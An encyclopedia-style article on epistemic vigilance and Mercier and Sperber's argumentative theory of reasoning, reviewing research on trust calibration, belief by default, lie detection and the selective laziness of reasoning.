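# Epistemic vigilance and the argumentative theory of human reasoning

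## What are epistemic vigilance and the argumentative theory of reasoning?

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental mechanisms that listeners use to judge speakers and messages in order to avoid misinformation. The argumentative theory of reasoning holds that humans evolved the ability to reason mainly because it let them produce arguments and evaluate the arguments of others. Distrust connects the two ideas, since on this theory speakers use arguments to convince listeners who will not simply take their word.

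Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, cognitive scientists at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, did the most to develop both ideas. In *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, Sperber (2001) argued that even when communication works as it should, many of the beliefs people pick up from others are probably false. *Epistemic Vigilance*, by Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), expanded that argument, as the philosopher Michaelian has noted, and gave a general account of how people filter what they hear. A year later, Mercier and Sperber's *Why do humans reason?* used the argumentative theory to reinterpret several decades of experiments on reasoning and decision making.

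Their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) added a second social function to argument, giving reasons to justify oneself, and called the whole view "interactionist". In an interview with Boyd (2018), *Evolution and the Enigma of Reason*, they said that the basic idea was as old as Greek philosophy and rhetoric, and that their contribution was to put it in evolutionary terms and bring evidence to it. The most recent statement of the theory is Mercier's (2025) encyclopedia entry, *Reasoning and Argumentation*, which lists arguments with chatbots among the open questions.

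### The problem of communication

Humans rely on what others tell them far more than other animals do, which exposes them to other people's errors and lies. Errors are the smaller problem. Sperber and colleagues point out that other people are wrong no more often than the listener is and know things the listener doesn't, so even trusting their competence blindly might be beneficial. The larger problem is that a speaker's interests can differ from the listener's. A listener puts effort into understanding a message and hopes to get true and relevant information in return. A speaker hopes to produce some effect in the listener, so the best message for the speaker is whichever one does that, true or false. These aims coincide when parents teach their children or two people have to coordinate on a job, but in much of the rest of life they differ at least a little.

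Communication lasts only if both senders and receivers gain from it. Biologists first made this point about animal signals. If receivers lose by listening, they stop listening, and senders then have no reason to keep signalling. Some signals are reliable because they are hard or impossible to fake. A stag needs strength to carry large antlers, so the antlers are good evidence of strength, and anyone who says "I am not mute" proves it by speaking. Few of the things people tell each other can be verified this way, since a person can say "the bridge is safe" whether or not it is.

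The argument for vigilance is that people communicate constantly despite the risk of being misled, so they must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average. This gives only a loose bound on how well they filter out falsehoods, because listeners could believe a great many and still gain on balance.

People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust each other a good deal. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians do not fear each other, but each loosely monitors where the others are heading and pays closer attention when somebody staggers or charges. They can relax because everyone is monitoring. Similarly, a listener may follow a speaker's meaning as if he were going to accept it, without yet accepting it. Experiments can test whether listeners hold back like this or believe first and doubt later.

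### Trust calibration

People can filter messages through trust calibration, which means adjusting how much they believe a speaker according to that speaker's competence and goodwill. Both are necessary, since a speaker can mislead through ignorance or dishonesty. Both also vary with the topic and the occasion. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who is a good guide to Japanese prints unless she is selling one.

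Calibrating trust this finely takes effort, and people often settle for a general impression. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, participants rated the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked. The two sets of ratings correlated at .73, slightly higher than the .69 for attractiveness. Evidently people look for signs of trustworthiness almost at once, but it is much less clear that they find them. People are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even with training and even when the speaker is a three-year-old child.

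If demeanour is a poor guide, people can judge accurately whom to trust only by other cues, such as whether the speaker has been right before, whether she was in a position to know, and what she stands to gain. Children begin to use such cues by the age of three, when they prefer informants who have been accurate and who seem kind. At four they can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information, even though he presents himself as helpful.

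### Plausibility checking

The other filter is plausibility checking, which Mercier and Sperber call coherence checking. Listeners compare the content of a message with what they already believe. A few messages can be judged without this comparison, since a logical proof is believable and a contradiction unbelievable whoever presents them. All other messages have to be checked against background beliefs, and nobody can search through all of those each time someone speaks.

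Sperber and colleagues propose that the search for beliefs that conflict with a remark takes little extra effort, because it is a by-product of understanding the remark. To see the point of a remark, a listener has to recall some related beliefs and draw inferences from them together with the remark. Any clash with those beliefs shows up at this stage, and the listener needs to do further work only if there is one.

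The listener's response depends on how strongly he holds the belief and how far he trusts the speaker. If a drunk in the street announces that there is a white elephant around the corner, the listener dismisses the claim. If Gil looks to be in his early twenties but says he is 29, the listener corrects his own guess, because Gil should know his age. The choice is harder when the belief and the trust are both strong. Suppose the listener believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy, whom he trusts, says that Gil is 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so he must either lower his opinion of Lucy's reliability or give up the belief that Gil is a doctor. He will tend to make whichever change disturbs the rest of his beliefs least. The two filters therefore interact, since a listener can accept an implausible message because he trusts the speaker, or lose some trust in the speaker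 because the message is implausible.

This check takes little effort, but it uses only the beliefs that the remark happened to bring to mind, so it may miss a relevant fact the listener knows well. It also tests only whether the remark fits the listener's beliefs, so someone with false beliefs will find true messages implausible.

### How an argument gets past distrust

A speaker may want to tell a listener something that he will not accept on her word. She might cite credentials, such as being a doctor. If she has none, she can use the listener's own plausibility check. She offers premises that he already believes or will readily accept from her, and shows him that accepting them but rejecting her conclusion would be less coherent than accepting the premises and conclusion together.

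Sperber and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Paul Grice. Andy remarks that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he does, but expects Andy to disagree if she just says so. Instead, she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the trips himself, and if not, he has no reason to doubt her about them. Once he considers them alongside what he knows about why a single man might keep travelling to the same city, a girlfriend in New York seems rather likely. Barbara has brought in a fact that Andy left out when he first considered the question, so he can accept her conclusion without trusting her more than before.

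The argument reduces how much Andy has to trust Barbara, but if he didn't know about the trips, he still has to take her word for them. This is normal in everyday arguments. *The Argumentative Theory* (Mercier, 2016) gives the example of a man who tells his partner to take subway line B. He may not persuade her with that alone, but he probably will if he adds that line A wasn't working that morning. She accepts the reason because it is a small, specific report that he has no motive to invent. Arguments like this work because the listener trusts the premises more readily than the conclusion, so a speaker who is willing to lie about the premises can exploit that trust. Only purely logical or mathematical arguments don't depend on the speaker's honesty at all.

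### Inference and reasoning

Many psychologists use "reasoning" for any drawing of conclusions. The argumentative theory depends on a narrower sense, closer to the everyday one. An inference is any process that takes in information and produces a new belief, expectation or plan that the information supports. Recognising a face and catching a ball both involve inference. The steps are unconscious, and people are aware of the result at most. Reasoning, in this narrower sense, is drawing a conclusion while attending to the reasons for it. By that definition, infants and animals make inferences constantly but, as far as anyone knows, do not reason.

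Mercier and Sperber also claim that reasoning itself relies on intuition. Most people find Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" a good argument but can say little about why, and philosophers still dispute the matter. People just see that the conclusion follows. They could support that judgment with a further argument, but someone would have to judge that argument too, so the chain eventually ends in a step that simply seems right. Mercier and Sperber therefore posit a specialised mechanism for assessing reasons. It takes in a premise and a conclusion and produces a feeling of how strongly, if at all, the premise supports the conclusion. Conscious thought is involved when a person strings several such steps together, puts them into words, or decides to accept a conclusion because the case for it feels strong enough.

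Reasoning is a narrow mechanism that deals only with reasons. It looks like an all-purpose faculty because there can be reasons for anything.

### Three puzzles

Experiments on reasoning lean heavily on a few short problems, and three of them matter here.

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, but most people immediately think of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05.

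*The married-person problem.* Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The options are "yes", "no" and "impossible to tell". The answer is yes, whether or not Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at John, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. It is tempting to answer "impossible to tell" because the problem leaves out whether Linda is married.

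In the Wason selection task, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether a rule is true. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The K is irrelevant. The 4 is too, since the rule does not require even numbers to have vowels behind them. Only about one person in ten gets this right alone, and the usual mistake is to choose the 4 and neglect the 7.

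People apparently make that mistake because they pick the cards that the rule mentions, rather than because they prefer evidence that confirms it. If the rule is changed to say that a card with a vowel does *not* have an even number on the other side, people still pick E and 4, which is now the right answer. Mercier and Sperber conclude that people choose the cards intuitively and reason afterwards to justify their choice.

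All three puzzles have a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that anyone can demonstrate in a few sentences from premises everyone accepts. Disputes about politics or medicine seldom have answers that are so easy to demonstrate, so success in arguing about the puzzles may not carry over to those disputes.

### The contrast with dual-process theories

Many psychologists explain the puzzles with a dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast, effortless, unconscious and usually right. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and on this view it exists largely to catch System 1's mistakes. The 10-cent answer comes from System 1, and a person who stops to do the algebra is using System 2.

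Mercier and Sperber accept that people have the intuition and that reflection could correct it, but they object that it rarely does. Anyone who has been to school can solve the equation for the ball, yet most people stay with 10 cents. "The idea of a failed superpower makes little sense," they write in their book, in a line that Boyd quotes back to them. A mechanism that evolved to correct intuitions ought to look for faults in them, but once people have an answer, they mostly look for reasons to support it.

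The disagreement is about function in the biologist's sense, meaning the effect of a trait that explains why it evolved and persisted. A trait can have several functions. Human feet are used for both walking and running, but the flat-footed stance suits walking better, which is evidence that walking is their main function. Mercier and Sperber make the same kind of claim about reasoning. They accept that it sometimes corrects an intuition or helps a solitary thinker, but claim that its design suits argument better.

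Failure on these puzzles does not rule out the dual-process view. Psychologists invented them to trip people up, so the results reveal little about how often reflection helps in ordinary life. Mercier and Sperber themselves remark that demonstrations of error are easier to publish than reports of success.

Their own account of the mechanism has also changed. In 2011 they described reasoning as a relatively demanding activity that fails relatively often, and asked why it should exist. Mercier's 2025 entry presents it as one more System 1 mechanism, which is quick, effortless and largely unconscious when it handles reasons in a social setting, and poor at any other task. The two descriptions are compatible if reasoning is demanding and prone to failure mainly when used outside its proper function, but the later claim is much bolder and preserves less of the original division between two systems.

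### What the theory predicts

If reasoning evolved for argument, people should reason differently when they produce arguments and when they evaluate them.

The argumentative theory predicts that people will look mainly for reasons that support their own view when they produce arguments, because a speaker who wants to convince someone has no use for points on the other side. This tendency is called myside bias, or often confirmation bias. It should lead her to support her own claims and argue against opposing ones, rather than to favour confirmation in general. Mercier and Sperber also distinguish it from simply trusting one's memory. A man who looks for his keys in the trousers where he remembers leaving them, without first considering the jacket, is not reasoning, so his search is not an example of biased reasoning.

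They are less clear about where the bias should appear. In one passage they predict it only in argumentative situations, but a page or so later they write that finding it only in argumentative settings would count against the theory. The two statements are consistent if someone who is alone but expects to defend an opinion is also in an "argumentative situation", and they do think that much solitary reasoning is of this kind. But then the prediction is hard to disprove, since almost any bias in a solitary thinker can be explained as preparation for a debate.

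Producers should also be lazy. Mercier illustrates this with a couple, Martin and Sarah, who are choosing between a flat in Brooklyn and one in Soho. Martin argues that Brooklyn would shorten his commute. Sarah could reply that it would lengthen hers, that she has had the longer journey for years, or that the new route is unpleasant. Martin could prepare for all of these replies, but it takes less effort to offer his first decent reason, wait to hear her objection, and answer that one. This does him no harm in a conversation, but it looks like shallow thinking in a laboratory, where nobody answers back.

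At least when someone challenges a view they care about, listeners should be demanding enough to reject weak arguments and objective enough to accept strong ones, even if those are unwelcome or come from speakers they distrust. Otherwise they would gain nothing by listening.

The theory uses these expectations to predict when reasoning should help and when it should do harm. A person who reasons alone from a firm intuition collects reasons for it without examining them closely, so he should become more confident but no more accurate. A group whose members already agree does the same and may drift towards a more extreme position. People who disagree and talk it through should do best, because each side wants to find fault with the other's weak arguments. Mercier adds that the participants must share some interest in getting the answer right, so the prediction does not cover opponents who are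 trying to impress an audience.

The last prediction is that when people have no clear intuition about what to choose, reasoning should push them towards the option that is easiest to justify, which may not be the one that suits them best. In an experiment by Christopher Hsee that Mercier and Sperber cite, participants chose between a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach, worth two dollars, and a small heart-shaped one worth fifty cents. Sixty-eight percent took the cockroach, although 54 percent expected to enjoy the heart more. Size and price are easier to defend as reasons than disgust at a shape, which sounds silly. Itamar Simonson found a similar pattern with beer. Adding a third beer that was no better than one of the original two but cost more made people more likely to choose that original beer, which now looked like a bargain. The effect grew when they had to justify their choice.

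Much of this was already known when Mercier and Sperber wrote. They concede that most of their predictions also follow from other theories, and base their case on offering a single explanation of why the biases exist. That is an advantage, but explaining known results is easier than predicting new ones. Their riskier claim is that people are more critical when evaluating others' arguments than when producing their own. If people were equally lax with both, the account of why reasoning evolved would lack the critical listeners it depends on.

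### Bad arguments that sound good

Mercier and Sperber argue that speakers want to persuade but listeners want to be right, and that arguing would make no evolutionary sense if listeners could not tell good arguments from bad. As they put it to Boyd, if hearing other people's reasons misled humans more often than it informed them, humans would have evolved to stop listening. They therefore disagree with some readers who have taken the theory to mean that people argue chiefly to manipulate one another, or that rhetoric is enough to sway an audience.

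The theory covers fluent but faulty arguments only briefly. A speaker may offer an invalid argument and hope that nobody notices. She may also use arguments her audience can't follow or mix in appeals to emotion, which tends to serve her interests better than theirs. Mercier and Sperber expect an arms race, at least in some cultures, in which more careful listeners force speakers to argue better, which in turn forces listeners to take more care. They also expect weak reasons to succeed when the listener already agrees or has little at stake. In a study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, an empty reason made people more likely to agree to a request, but the effect mostly disappeared when the stakes were higher.

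The theory does not imply that polished nonsense will generally win or that it will generally fail. Listeners judge the strength of an argument by intuition, so a weak argument could in principle feel strong. According to the theory, this feeling tracks real strength fairly well when people care about the question, but there is no estimate of how often it misleads or how much a listener has to know before he can rely on it. The evolutionary argument concerns the overall benefit from all the arguments people hear, most of them about small matters among people who cooperate, so a listener can benefit overall even if one kind of speaker regularly misleads him.

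## Do people check what they are told, or believe it by default?

In Sperber and colleagues' account, listeners work out what a speaker means before deciding whether to accept it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that this is impossible because people believe a statement as soon as they understand it, and rejecting it takes an extra step to undo the belief. Gilbert called this the Spinozan model, after the philosopher Spinoza. In the rival Cartesian model, people can understand an idea without believing it until they have judged whether it is true.

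The two models usually predict the same outcome, because people usually finish checking. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) compare them to two ways of tagging library books. One librarian puts red tags on novels and blue tags on factual books, while another saves effort by tagging only the novels. Both can tell fact from fiction until someone shelves a new novel before the librarian has read it. The librarian who uses two colours sees no tag and knows that he hasn't checked the book, but the other takes it for fact. Gilbert and colleagues tried to interrupt people at this stage, before they could finish checking what they had been told.

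### Interrupting people before they can disbelieve

In one experiment, 35 students at the University of Texas were told that they would be learning Hopi words. Sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" appeared on a screen, usually followed by the word "true" or "false". The Hopi words were made up, so the students could judge the sentences only by these labels. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after the label appeared, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Later they said whether each sentence had been true, false, unlabelled or new to them.

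Without the interruption, students correctly identified 55 percent of both the true and the false sentences. With it, they did about as well on the true ones (58 percent) but much worse on the false ones (35 percent). They mistook false sentences for true ones 33 percent of the time, up from 21 percent. This accounts for a little over half of the lost accuracy, and the rest came from forgetting the label or the sentence. The data are limited, since each student saw only two interrupted sentences labeled "false".

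In another experiment, women watched videos of smiling men, some of whom were supposedly only pretending to be happy. Interrupting the women cut the share of pretenders they correctly identified from 65 to 35 percent, but again did not worsen their memory for the sincere men. The result was the same whether they learned that a man was pretending before or after they saw his face. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people cannot start by doubting, even when they are warned. In a third experiment, students who had learned the facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, were more likely to call a false sentence about it true if they had speed-read that sentence a few seconds earlier.

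Mandelbaum (2014) defends a strong version of this view, arguing that people generally believe what others say even when they know it is false, much as someone can get angry at a rock while knowing that the anger makes no sense. *Belief*, a more recent defence, adds that people use what they accepted under distraction as premises in further inferences, as they do with beliefs.

### Replies to Gilbert

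Sperber and colleagues object that the Hopi sentences gave participants no reason to be vigilant. If it is false that a Monishna is a star, nothing follows, so there is little point in remembering it. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran similar experiments with statements whose falsity would be informative, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find automatic acceptance. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. When the claims were plausible, people mistook false claims for true more often than true claims for false, but the pattern reversed with implausible claims. This reversal is hard to explain if people first accept every claim, whatever its content.

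There is also a problem with how Gilbert measured belief. If the interruption makes people forget both labels equally often, and they guess "true" when they have forgotten, they will guess right about the true sentences and wrong about the false ones, which is the same pattern that automatic belief would produce. Gilbert and colleagues had considered this, and pointed out that students who misidentified sentences they had never seen tended to call them false, and that students did not hesitate longer over interrupted sentences, as they might if they were guessing. But people may guess differently about a sentence they recognise than about one they have never seen.

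Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, showed 208 people claims about fictitious brands, most with a badge saying that a consumer institute had found the claim true or false. Most badges said "true" for one group and "false" for the other. Using a statistical model to separate memory from guessing, they estimated how often people who recognised a claim also remembered its badge. In the mostly-true group the estimates were .62 for "true" badges and .66 for "false" ones, and in the mostly-false group they were .61 and .57. Neither difference was significant. If people tagged only falsehoods, as the Spinozan model says, they should have remembered the "false" badges better. The study did not repeat Gilbert's experiment, because participants were not interrupted. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, describe an earlier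 study by Nadarevic and Erdfelder that did add a distraction. It impaired memory for both labels when the statements were trivia, but only for the label "true" when they were nonsense, which is the reverse of what Gilbert found. Antes and colleagues also cite work by Street and Kingstone in which the bias towards "true" disappeared once people could answer "unsure".

The best evidence for Gilbert's side comes from a different kind of task. In 1993 he and two colleagues had people read crime reports in which false statements, printed in red, made the crime sound better or worse. The false statements influenced the prison sentences proposed by readers who had to search for digits at the same time. In *The Power of the Truth Bias* (2018), Pantazi, Kissine and Klein turned this into a listening task for French-speaking students in Brussels. One voice read the true parts of each report and another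 read the false parts, and the students knew which voice was which. Half of them also had to count every form of the verb *avoir*. The students judged the criminal more harshly when the false statements made him look worse, by about half a standard deviation, and the effect was just as large among those who had nothing to count.

This result undermines Gilbert's explanation, since people with attention to spare should have been able to reject the false statements. But it also shows that false information can affect people who have been plainly told to disregard it, and guessing about labels cannot easily explain a harsher judgment. Pantazi and colleagues found a weaker bias when they presented the statements as a list, as Hasson's team and many other critics had done. A false detail may be harder to discard once it has become part of a story. The students may still have known that the details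 were false, since a detail can influence people who don't believe it.

In *Effective filtering*, Grodniewicz proposes a compromise in which a fast check compares the content of a statement with whatever the listener readily has in mind, and a slower check considers who said it. The fast check rejects "Soft soap is edible", but a plausible falsehood passes and becomes a belief, which the listener may revise when they consider the source. This account fits the plausibility results better than either of Gilbert's models, and it implies that doubts about a speaker often come too late to prevent belief.

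### The truth-default theory

Timothy Levine, who studies deception, also thinks people believe by default, but his claim is about speakers rather than sentences. According to his truth-default theory, people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts, or a warning from someone else.

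Levine thinks this presumption is sensible because most people are honest most of the time. In surveys from several countries, people report telling one or two lies a day on average, mostly white lies, and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. These surveys depend on people reporting their lies honestly. They also cannot show what proportion of statements are lies, because nobody has a good count of the true ones.

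### How well people detect lies

In a typical lie-detection experiment, people watch videos of strangers and say who is lying. Usually half the statements are lies, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis (2006) found an average accuracy of about 54 percent, and a later survey by Aldert Vrij found 54.25 percent. Police officers and customs officials are not significantly more accurate.

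Liars give few reliable signs that they are lying. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64 percent of people said that liars look away. Vrij reviewed 46 studies of whether they do. Liars looked away more than truth-tellers in five studies and less in six, and the other 35 found no relationship.

Levine suggests that people score slightly above chance at detecting lies because a few people lie so badly that almost everyone can spot them. He compares the task to a true-or-false exam of 100 questions. If ten are so easy that everybody gets them right and the rest are so hard that everybody guesses, the average score will be about 55, and strong and weak students will hardly differ. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers vary more than judges, which supports this explanation.

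The 54 percent figure can mislead, though, because accuracy depends on how many of the statements are honest. If *h* is the share of honest statements, *t* the share of these that a listener believes, and *c* the share of lies she catches, then

accuracy = *h* × *t* + (1 − *h*) × *c*.

Suppose a trusting listener believes 70 percent of honest statements and catches 38 percent of lies (the figures are invented). If half the statements are lies, she is right 54 percent of the time. If only a tenth are lies, she is right about 67 percent of the time, though she is no better at telling lies from truth, and someone who believed everything would be right 90 percent of the time. So the experiments show that people are bad at picking out lies, but not that they are often deceived in ordinary life.

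The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker objects that laboratories are poor places to test a skill people learn among friends and family. A teenager might judge her old classmates' honesty well but struggle at a new school full of practised liars. Grodniewicz replies that researchers have tested friends, couples, and parents with their children. In many of these studies, people did worse than with strangers, though they felt more confident. Even in the better results, accuracy was no higher than 65 percent.

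### Evidence that people are wary

Children do well at a different task, in which they already know something about the speaker. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, ran three studies with puppets. In the first, the experimenters described one puppet as kind and another as mean, and three-year-olds preferred the kind one as an informant. In the second, the experimenters said that a puppet was a "big liar" who always told lies. Three-year-olds still tended to believe it, while children of four and over concluded that the opposite of what it said was true. In the third, the children heard only that the puppet was mean and did not want them to find a sweet, so they had to work out for themselves that it would lie about where the sweet was. Children began to manage this at about four and kept improving over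 the next two years. Mascaro and Sperber conclude that avoiding malicious speakers, understanding that a lie is false, and understanding that someone means to deceive are separate abilities that develop at different times.

Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony*, accepts these findings but points out that the experimenters told the children whom to distrust. The studies show how children respond to a warning, but in most conversations nobody gives them one.

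Adults also tend to give advice too little weight. In the usual experiment, someone estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate, and can then revise her own. People typically move well short of halfway towards the other estimate, even though splitting the difference would on average make them more accurate. This hardly seems gullible, but it is poorly calibrated, because they ignore useful information. These experiments don't show much about how people respond to lies, because the adviser usually has no reason to deceive.

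Mercier extends the case to whole societies in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that propaganda, advertising and election campaigns mostly fail to change minds, and work best on people who are already inclined to agree. Nazi radio propaganda, for example, increased antisemitism where it was already strong and seems to have backfired where it was weak. He also argues that people often profess false rumours without acting on them. Many Americans said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive, but almost none of them tried to rescue anyone.

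This evidence is stronger against the idea that audiences believe whatever they hear than for the idea that they judge it well. Someone who ignores every campaign, honest or dishonest, is also hard to persuade. Propaganda that only strengthens existing beliefs can still do harm if those beliefs are false.

### Michaelian's objection

Sperber and colleagues hold that communication would not have lasted unless listeners were vigilant. Michaelian's argument against this runs as follows:

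1. If speakers deceived listeners too often, communication would collapse, and it hasn't.
2. Vigilance can explain this only if it works. Listeners must catch a good many lies, and not merely be on the lookout for them.
3. Listeners detect lies barely better than chance.
4. So vigilance contributes little to the reliability of what people hear.
5. Something else must therefore keep most speakers honest.

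Michaelian argues that people are mostly honest because lying is difficult and risky. A liar has to invent a consistent story, hold back the truth, and watch both himself and his listener. Most people also feel bad about lying, and those who get caught lose the trust of others. Michaelian gives vigilance a small role. When a speaker behaves oddly, for instance by suddenly becoming very nervous, the listener stops to think about whether to believe him, and Michaelian expects that judgment to be fairly reliable. But he sees no need for constant unconscious monitoring, which would take more effort and catch few lies.

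Michaelian argues that lies must be rare, based partly on surveys that he admits are too limited to settle the matter. He also infers it from the fact that communication survives even though listeners are poor at detecting lies. Sperber and colleagues also start from the fact that communication survives, but they infer that listeners must be vigilant. Neither inference can show on its own which explanation is right.

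### Sperber's reply

Sperber (2013), in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant*, answers that Michaelian has reversed cause and effect, and that speakers are honest largely because their listeners are vigilant. Grodniewicz quotes his reasoning that "falsehoods may be disbelieved, and dishonesty may have reputational costs." Listeners don't have to spot a lie as they hear it. According to Levine, most lies come to light later, when the liar confesses or evidence turns up. If Sperber is right, a low rate of lying doesn't show that vigilance is useless, because vigilance helps keep the rate low.

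Michaelian had anticipated part of this. He agrees that people often discover lies later and punish the liar, but he calls that ordinary sensitivity to evidence and reserves "vigilance" for detecting deception in real time. Sperber and colleagues don't require detection to be immediate, so the disagreement on this point is mostly about what the word "vigilance" covers.

Sperber and Michaelian still differ over how much of people's honesty depends on listeners. Fear of being found out depends on them, but inventing a story takes effort whoever is listening. Michaelian adds that many claims are hard to verify and that people often forget who told them what, which limits how far punishment can deter lying. Grodniewicz cites an analysis by Johannes Abeler and colleagues that pooled 429 experiments with more than 44,000 participants. The participants rolled a die or made a similar random draw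 in private and were paid according to the number they reported. They gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The only models that fitted the results were those in which people want both to be honest and to look honest. Sperber would expect the wish to look honest. The wish to be honest fits Michaelian's view better, although Sperber could say that people acquire it because getting caught does them so much harm.

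Grodniewicz thinks both views are right on different timescales. Filtering doesn't reliably stop a listener from believing a particular lie, but some people catch some lies, which makes lying risky and reduces the number of lies everyone hears. A trusting person can therefore be fairly safe as long as others are checking. This protection is weaker when nobody can trace the speaker, or when the speaker has little reputation to lose, such as a passing stranger or a machine. Michaelian himself suggests that a strong presumption of honesty may have suited small groups better than it suits modern life, with its many one-off encounters.

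### What counts as gullible?

On Gilbert's theory, people briefly believe a statement in order to understand it. If that counts as gullibility, everyone is gullible, including people who reject the statement a second later. Sperber and colleagues would disagree, because they contrast vigilance with blind trust, and a listener who accepts a statement provisionally but drops it as soon as there is reason to doubt it is not trusting blindly. Levine would add that trusting people by default is a good policy, even though it occasionally leads someone to believe a skilled liar who gave no cause for suspicion. Mercier cares most about whether messages get people to act against their own interests, so he would hardly count an idle belief in a silly rumour as gullibility.

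The disagreement between Levine and Sperber is almost entirely about words. Sperber and colleagues ask how people could recognise when to be suspicious if they weren't already vigilant, and Grodniewicz argues that Levine's triggers need the same low-level monitoring that Sperber describes. Michaelian would reply that ordinary attention to a speaker is enough to notice odd behaviour, with no special mechanism. This difference is real, but it concerns how the mind is built rather than how often people are fooled. The dispute with Gilbert is also substantive, since his model makes predictions about memory, and the better-controlled experiments mostly go against it.

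Shieber, in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, rejects the choice between gullible and vigilant. He agrees that people monitor one another closely but thinks they mainly track status, not truth. In one experiment he cites, adults and even children predicted election results with over 70 percent accuracy by judging from photographs which candidate looked more competent. Looks are a poor guide to competence, so voters seem to be responding to something largely unrelated to it. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats quick impressions of a face as evidence of good judgment, but less of a problem for the claim that people can learn whom to trust from a speaker's record, as young children do. Shieber doubts that children can do better than adults, who are bad at detecting lies, but the typical lie-detection experiment shows adults a stranger on video and gives them no track record to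 use.

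## Are people stricter with other people's arguments than with their own?

The argumentative theory depends on people judging other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Hugo Mercier and three colleagues call this difference selective laziness. They argue that people hardly check the reasons they give for their own views but properly check other people's, at least when they disagree with the conclusion.

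For a long time, the evidence that people are lax with their own arguments and the evidence that they are strict with other people's came from separate studies. People who have to justify an opinion often give reasons that make only superficial sense, and people who work alone on puzzles like the bat and ball mostly keep their wrong first answer. Yet they tend to accept the right answer once someone argues for it. This comparison is unfair because people with a wrong answer can only have a bad argument for it, while the argument that changes their mind is a good one. A fair test would have the same person judge the same argument twice, once as its author and once as a listener. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, did this by tricking people into judging their own arguments as if a stranger had written them.

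### Choice blindness

The trick depends on choice blindness, people's frequent failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for a different one. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by showing 120 students pairs of photographs of women's faces. The students chose the more attractive face in each pair, and the experimenter handed them the photograph and asked for their reasons. On some trials he used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. According to the textbook *Thinking and Intelligence*, the students spotted only 13 percent of these switches at once and mentioned about another 10 percent afterwards, and in the remaining cases they gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

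The effect also occurs with opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg surveyed people on moral questions and secretly reversed some of their answers. More than half missed a reversal and went on to argue coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

In these studies, people defended a view that was not theirs. Trouche and colleagues also did the reverse, presenting people's own answers, and the arguments they had written for them, as someone else's.

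### The two experiments

In the first experiment, 237 Americans recruited online solved five short logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. The problems were syllogisms with one premise left out. For example, a problem might say that a shop sells apples and that none of its apples are organic, then ask what follows about the shop's fruit. The missing premise is that apples are fruit, so it follows that some of the fruit is not organic. But it is easy to conclude wrongly that none of it is organic, or that nothing follows.

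In the second phase, participants saw the same problems again. Each problem came with a reminder of their own answer and with the answer and argument of "another participant", and they could change their answer. On four of the problems, the reminder was accurate and the experimenters had written the opposing argument. On the remaining problem, the answer and argument attributed to someone else were the participant's own, and the reminder was false. Participants who had answered wrongly saw the valid answer presented as their own, and those who had answered correctly saw the most common wrong answer.

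At the end, the experimenters described the trick and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Fifty-three percent said they had. Trouche and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis, along with three people who had switched to a third answer. Of the 108 who remained, 56 percent rejected their own argument and kept the answer they wrongly believed was theirs. They were more likely to reject bad arguments. Sixty-six percent of those whose argument supported an invalid answer rejected it, compared with 41 percent of those whose answer had been valid.

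This left open how critical people had been while writing their arguments. The second experiment therefore added an initial phase in which its 174 participants gave a fast, intuitive answer to each problem. They then saw the problems again and could change their answers as they wrote an argument for each. If people check their own arguments, they should abandon wrong answers at this point more often than right ones. Among those who later missed the trick, 20 percent abandoned a wrong answer to the crucial problem and 24 percent abandoned a right one. The second look at the problems also did not improve the average score across all participants, which was 2.9 out of five both before and after they wrote their arguments.

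The last phase repeated the trick. This time, 58 percent of the participants who didn't notice it rejected their own argument, and they again rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

| Experiment | Own argument supported | Accepted it | Rejected it | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | a valid answer | 26 | 18 | 41% |
| First | an invalid answer | 22 | 42 | 66% |
| Second | a valid answer | 21 | 16 | 43% |
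| Second | an invalid answer | 15 | 34 | 69% |

Trouche and colleagues conclude that people are more critical of arguments they take to be someone else's, and also better at telling good ones from bad ones. The evidence that people are better at telling them apart is stronger than the evidence that they are more critical overall.

### How much of the improvement came from judging arguments?

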